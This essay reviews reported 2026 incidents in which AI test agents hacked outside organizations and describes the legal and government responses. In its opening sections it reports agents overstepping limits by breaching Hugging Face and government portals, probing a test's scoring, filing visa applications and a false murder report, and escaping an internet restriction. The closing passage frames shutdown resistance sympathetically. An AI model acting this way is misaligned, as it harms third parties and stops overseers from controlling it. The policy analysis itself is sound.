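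## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

The EU and Colorado wrote their AI laws without a crisis. Something close to a crisis came in the summer of 2026, when American developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Governments responded with investigations, talks, a voluntary accord and many bills. But by the start of December Congress had passed none of those bills, and the main binding rules on American frontier developers came from states that had acted before the first attack became public.

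### What the agents did

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR, the testing organization, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

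Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, and added a fourth case in September. Meta and Google disclosed breaches too. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The portal was connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Ukrainian news site inshe.tv reports that an Anthropic test model filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department and sent the police a false report of a murder, without being told to do either.

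The damage was small by the standards of earlier disasters. The law firm Baker Botts noted in November that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused $1 billion in losses or widespread deaths (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)), whereas the elixir of 1937 killed more than 100 people. But the victims in 2026 were companies and governments, which can hire lawyers and call journalists, and it was clear which developers were responsible once they had admitted it. These incidents should therefore have been fairly easy for a state to act on, judging by the first two of the five questions asked of each case, which concern victims and responsible parties.

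### The law in July 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act had been in force since January. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains that it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. But the Act defines these incidents narrowly. Most of the definition covers events that kill or injure someone, and catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

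The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it to California would have depended mostly on the clause about deception, and a lawyer could have argued either side.

Hacking is a crime almost everywhere, but the main American law against it applies to people who break into a computer intentionally, so it may not cover a company whose software unexpectedly attacks a stranger's computer. According to inshe.tv, some American senators want the law to treat an offence by a program like one by a person, so that developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the program had no intent.

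The federal government had only a voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to create a framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly rules out using this framework to require a licence or any other advance approval.

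### The companies' pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September an agent in training at OpenAI got past a restriction on internet access. The company stopped that training run, paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, and later shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

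All of this was voluntary. It fits Bostrom's prediction about competition less well than Anthropic's policy change in February did, because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause and then paused anyway, with rivals close behind. But the pauses were partial, and most lasted only weeks. A developer whose agents have just attacked a stranger also has commercial reasons to stop, since a second attack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. No law set conditions for restarting, so each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

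### State laws

Illinois went further than California by requiring independent audits. Its governor signed the law on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The annual audits do not start until 2028. They are compliance audits, which check whether a developer is keeping to its safety plan, so they may reveal little about a danger the plan doesn't mention, such as agents finding a way to send one another messages.

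New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Tam describes Connecticut's law as narrower, with whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks. The law could still be useful, because a developer's employees will usually know about an escaped agent before anyone else.

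California's legislature has also considered who should check AI models. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that private organizations verify the safety of AI models, with verification optional for developers. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and put duties on the auditors rather than on developers. A good register would make Illinois-style audits more reliable, but it would not let an auditor stop a model.

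### The White House Accord

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) The companies agreed to internal controls and independent checks for their most powerful models. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

A voluntary commitment may have some indirect legal effect. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that publicly promised outside audits and never hired an auditor might have to explain itself at a hearing or face a claim that it had deceived customers. But the same risk gives a company's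 lawyers a reason to recommend promising less.

### Federal investigators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC later sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, according to inshe.tv. These demands are binding, and a company that ignores one can end up in court, but they do not require the companies to train or test their agents differently.

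Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Five days later the government's superintelligence group told AI companies to report model failures immediately. Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so the government probably could not penalize a company for staying silent. According to Inshe.tv, a presidential order also called for a legal definition of "superintelligence" within two months.

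Whoever receives the reports will need staff who can act on them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend power grids, hospitals and local governments against hackers. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent cuts to CISA's staff and budget have weakened it. In November senators proposed giving the agency about $2.68 billion and protecting its staffing. The administration and Congress chose to make the cuts and could reverse them without any new technology, so CISA's weakness gives less support than it may seem to for Hammond's prediction that governments would fail because they lack people and skill.

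### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments announced on 25 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) records that Trump and Xi had already agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue in May, so the July attack did not cause these talks. In May, the American side was mainly worried about criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful models.

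China and the United States held a first round of talks on AI in September, alongside trade talks, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, and the governments set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

The incident channel is the part most relevant to agents. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese electricity firm. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and have to guess whether the American government was attacking them. A telephone line would let American officials deny it. In July, however, OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably behind it. During that week, American officials would have had nothing useful to say. The channel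 would work much better if developers had to monitor their agents and report incidents quickly to their own government.

The governments also have to agree on what to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, described a similar agenda of shared risk grades, rules on what each side must report and how soon, and a wider discussion that includes other countries.

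Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The leaders also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

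Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued a binding rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Its purpose is to keep China behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump was readier to talk because he was confident in the American lead, but considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about the effect of Trump's confidence, the talks could become harder as China catches up, which is also when they would matter more.

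### Other countries

Australia opened an inquiry. Britain is relying mostly on existing law, as its regulators explained in October. The EU's AI Office questioned developers using powers it had under the AI Act from August.

Italy's response sounds the harshest. Inshe.tv reports that a company's failure to ensure the safety and human oversight of an AI system can now bring a prison sentence of up to five years, or eight if it endangers national security. Courts will also presume that the AI caused a victim's harm unless the company proves otherwise. The penalties probably result more from parliament's September 2025 instruction to the government to write such offences than from anything an agent did in 2026.

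South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but officials had promised companies at least a year before the first fines. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world, adopted twelve rules for agents in finance, including human approval before a risky operation. Its members decide whether to put such rules into law.

Inshe.tv says governments produced more AI laws, bills and lawsuits that autumn than they once did in several years. It may be right about the number, but it overstates how much the agents had to do with it, since several of the strictest measures were already under way.

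### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats (AFP, *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). They took nine seats from Republicans, the most in a midterm election since 1958 (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). In the House, they led by at least 259 seats to 173 on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

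AI seems to have mattered to voters. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the answers do not show how many people were thinking about agents. WilmerHale lists the concerns on which candidates campaigned as lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and does not include escaped agents. This is roughly what the backlash prediction implies, because households notice their electricity bills but have no contact with Hugging Face.

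The result makes a federal law more likely, but still not very likely while Trump opposes it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Democrats also have not settled who will write the bill. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

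States may be quicker. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments.

### Bills in Congress

Several of the main proposals were ready before the attack. The Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, would have required audits of four large developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Also in June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory incident reports and independent audits, and Anthropic published the framework for its own draft bill. Kefauver's drug bill was likewise ready before the thalidomide story broke.

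The proposals differ most in who could stop a dangerous model, and when.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk from developing, releasing or internally using it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
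| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA), through recommendations before release | Abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents that the system has caused |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the law itself | Superintelligence, plus a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists |

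These proposals would have applied differently to the July attack. The FRONTIER Act would cover OpenAI's agents, which were being tested and were not on sale, because it extends to development and internal use. The American AI Security Act covers models that a developer is about to release, so it would leave a gap much like the one for experimental drugs before 1962. Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The July attack was arguably both a cyberattack and an escape, but its damage was far below the draft's thresholds, so the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that something a thousand times worse was about to happen.

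The American AI Security Act would also give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with the option of 30 more, and let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The drug law of 1938 had a similar default in the company's favour. This default is a sensible protection against an agency that does nothing, but it also means that Congress could weaken the reviews by giving the NSA too few people to finish them.

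Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the ban on superintelligence in September. Their definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, get into secure systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting one of these criteria were enough, the ban would cover existing models, since agents broke into secure systems in July. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer could try to avoid the ban by keeping its system just short of one criterion.

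The Senate had its own draft by mid-September. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) reported that the bill combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block models, and would override state AI laws. Other bills would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies that made or ran those agents. LASST, an advocacy group, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

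Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, is already revising it. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

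### Should the government slow AI down?

Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any global regulation that would control or "stifle" AI, which he described as almost completely good, though it needed watching. There are reasonable arguments for this position. The incidents so far have done little damage, AI may bring large benefits, and a country that slows down alone may let its rival take the lead. The last point is Bostrom's argument about competition, used here as policy advice. It is much weaker against rules that demand little of developers, such as a duty to report break-ins, because filing a report would hardly slow a developer enough for China to take the lead.

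At the other end, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. A pause would address more dangers than an audit can, including ones nobody has thought of. But Congress would need China to pause too, or accept losing the American lead, and the September agreement does not include a pause.

The largest developers have themselves asked for some rules. OpenAI endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and Anthropic wrote its own bill. Like Amodei's June proposal, such a law would also bind their less careful rivals.

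Critics suspect that the rules would mainly protect the companies asking for them, partly because fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $5 million audit (an invented figure) would take 0.01% of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion and 1% at a company with $500 million. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by exempting small start-ups. It covers developers of very large models only if their AI business brings in over $500 million a year or their AI research costs over $1 billion a year.

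A better reason for suspicion is that the companies would help decide how strict the law is. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI (2026)), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for safety standards written by the government rather than AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. Consumer groups, AI safety organizations and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed the letter. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Developers can fairly say that one national rule is easier to follow than fifty, but whether the trade is a good one depends on whether the national rule is as strong as the state rules it replaces.

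Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute sees the coming deadlock as an opportunity for Congress to settle for a light law that deals with the main concerns and leaves innovation alone, since Trump can veto anything stricter. Londoño is probably right that only a light bill has much chance before 2029. But Democrats may prefer no bill, because a federal law that overrode state laws would take away rules that their own governors and legislatures can now write. The compromise is more plausible if it leaves state laws in place, but it would then offer AI companies much less.

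### How long a binding duty takes

| Date in 2026 | Response | Binding? | Prompted by the agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Illinois's audit law | Yes, with audits from 2028 | No |
| August and September | Company pauses | No | Yes |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Only a commitment to talk | Partly |
| 29 September | White House Accord | No | Largely |
| 30 September (confirmed) | FTC investigation | Yes, for documents | Apparently not at first |
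| 9 October | Federal call for incident reports | Doubtful | Yes |
| 16 November | Rule on renting restricted chips | Yes | No |

New York's reporting duty will start on 1 January 2027, 172 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. This is the closest the United States has come to a prompt legal response, but the timing is a coincidence because the governor had signed the act seven months before the attack. Congress had imposed no new duty on developers by 1 December 2026, 141 days after the attack.

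It is too early to call this a failure. Congress passed a law about nine months after the elixir deaths. On the same schedule, it would pass one in April 2027. Congress took only about three months after the press picked up the thalidomide story in 1962, but that time a revised bill was ready and President Kennedy was willing to sign it.

After the 2010 stock market crash, the SEC approved trading halts within five weeks because Congress had long ago given it the power to write rules for exchanges. Worryingly, no American agency has comparable power over AI developers. The EU's AI Office does, and it was sending formal questions by late August. If Congress passes a law, giving an agency the authority to write safety rules might therefore matter more than the particular rules in the law, because the agency could respond to the next incident without waiting for Congress.

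### Wages, copies and digital minds

Almost all of these measures address safety and security. They would make agents less likely to attack a hospital, for example, but would not stop a hospital from replacing its staff with agents that behave perfectly.

Senator Mark Warner wants a National Workforce Transition Fund, with money raised from AI data centres, to pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. He and the Republican senator Mike Rounds have also proposed a commission to identify measures that would help workers as AI changes the job market. Retraining helps workers whose next job is safe from machines, but in Hanson's scenario no such job pays much, so the fund would have to provide a permanent income. California's new law on dismissals by AI does not prevent employers from replacing workers with machines.

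China has gone further, at least in words. Inshe.tv reports that Beijing has demanded that companies develop AI without putting citizens out of work. If officials enforced this, it would be the only response of 2026 aimed directly at job loss, the scenario's central economic feature. But a factory that keeps workers it doesn't need would have higher costs than a foreign competitor that dismisses them. China's government may accept that cost for a while to avoid unrest.

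American voters have begun to limit the hardware that AI agents run on, though nobody has proposed a limit on the number of copies a company may run. In November they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, mostly out of concern for power bills, water and their neighbourhoods. If each running copy of an agent needed one kilowatt for its chips and cooling (an invented figure), a town that turned away a 100-megawatt data centre would be turning away 100,000 copies. The restrictions are binding, and local people have good reason to defend them. But the company can build in another state or country and sell the same work over the internet, so the restrictions are likely to move the copies without reducing their number much.

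Concern about electricity bills also produces large majorities. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal construction permits and protect households from the cost of supplying data centres with power. No AI safety bill has come close to that margin. Easier permits might also speed up data centre construction, in which case the law would both lower electricity bills and allow more copies of AI agents to run.

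None of the proposals described here would limit how developers treat the agents themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Sanders and Casar bill counts resistance to shutdown as a mark of superintelligence. Both are sensible precautions against software that attacks strangers, but an em that resisted shutdown would be trying to stay alive. A law could reduce this conflict by requiring developers to keep a system's files after an emergency shutdown, and investigators would want those files anyway.
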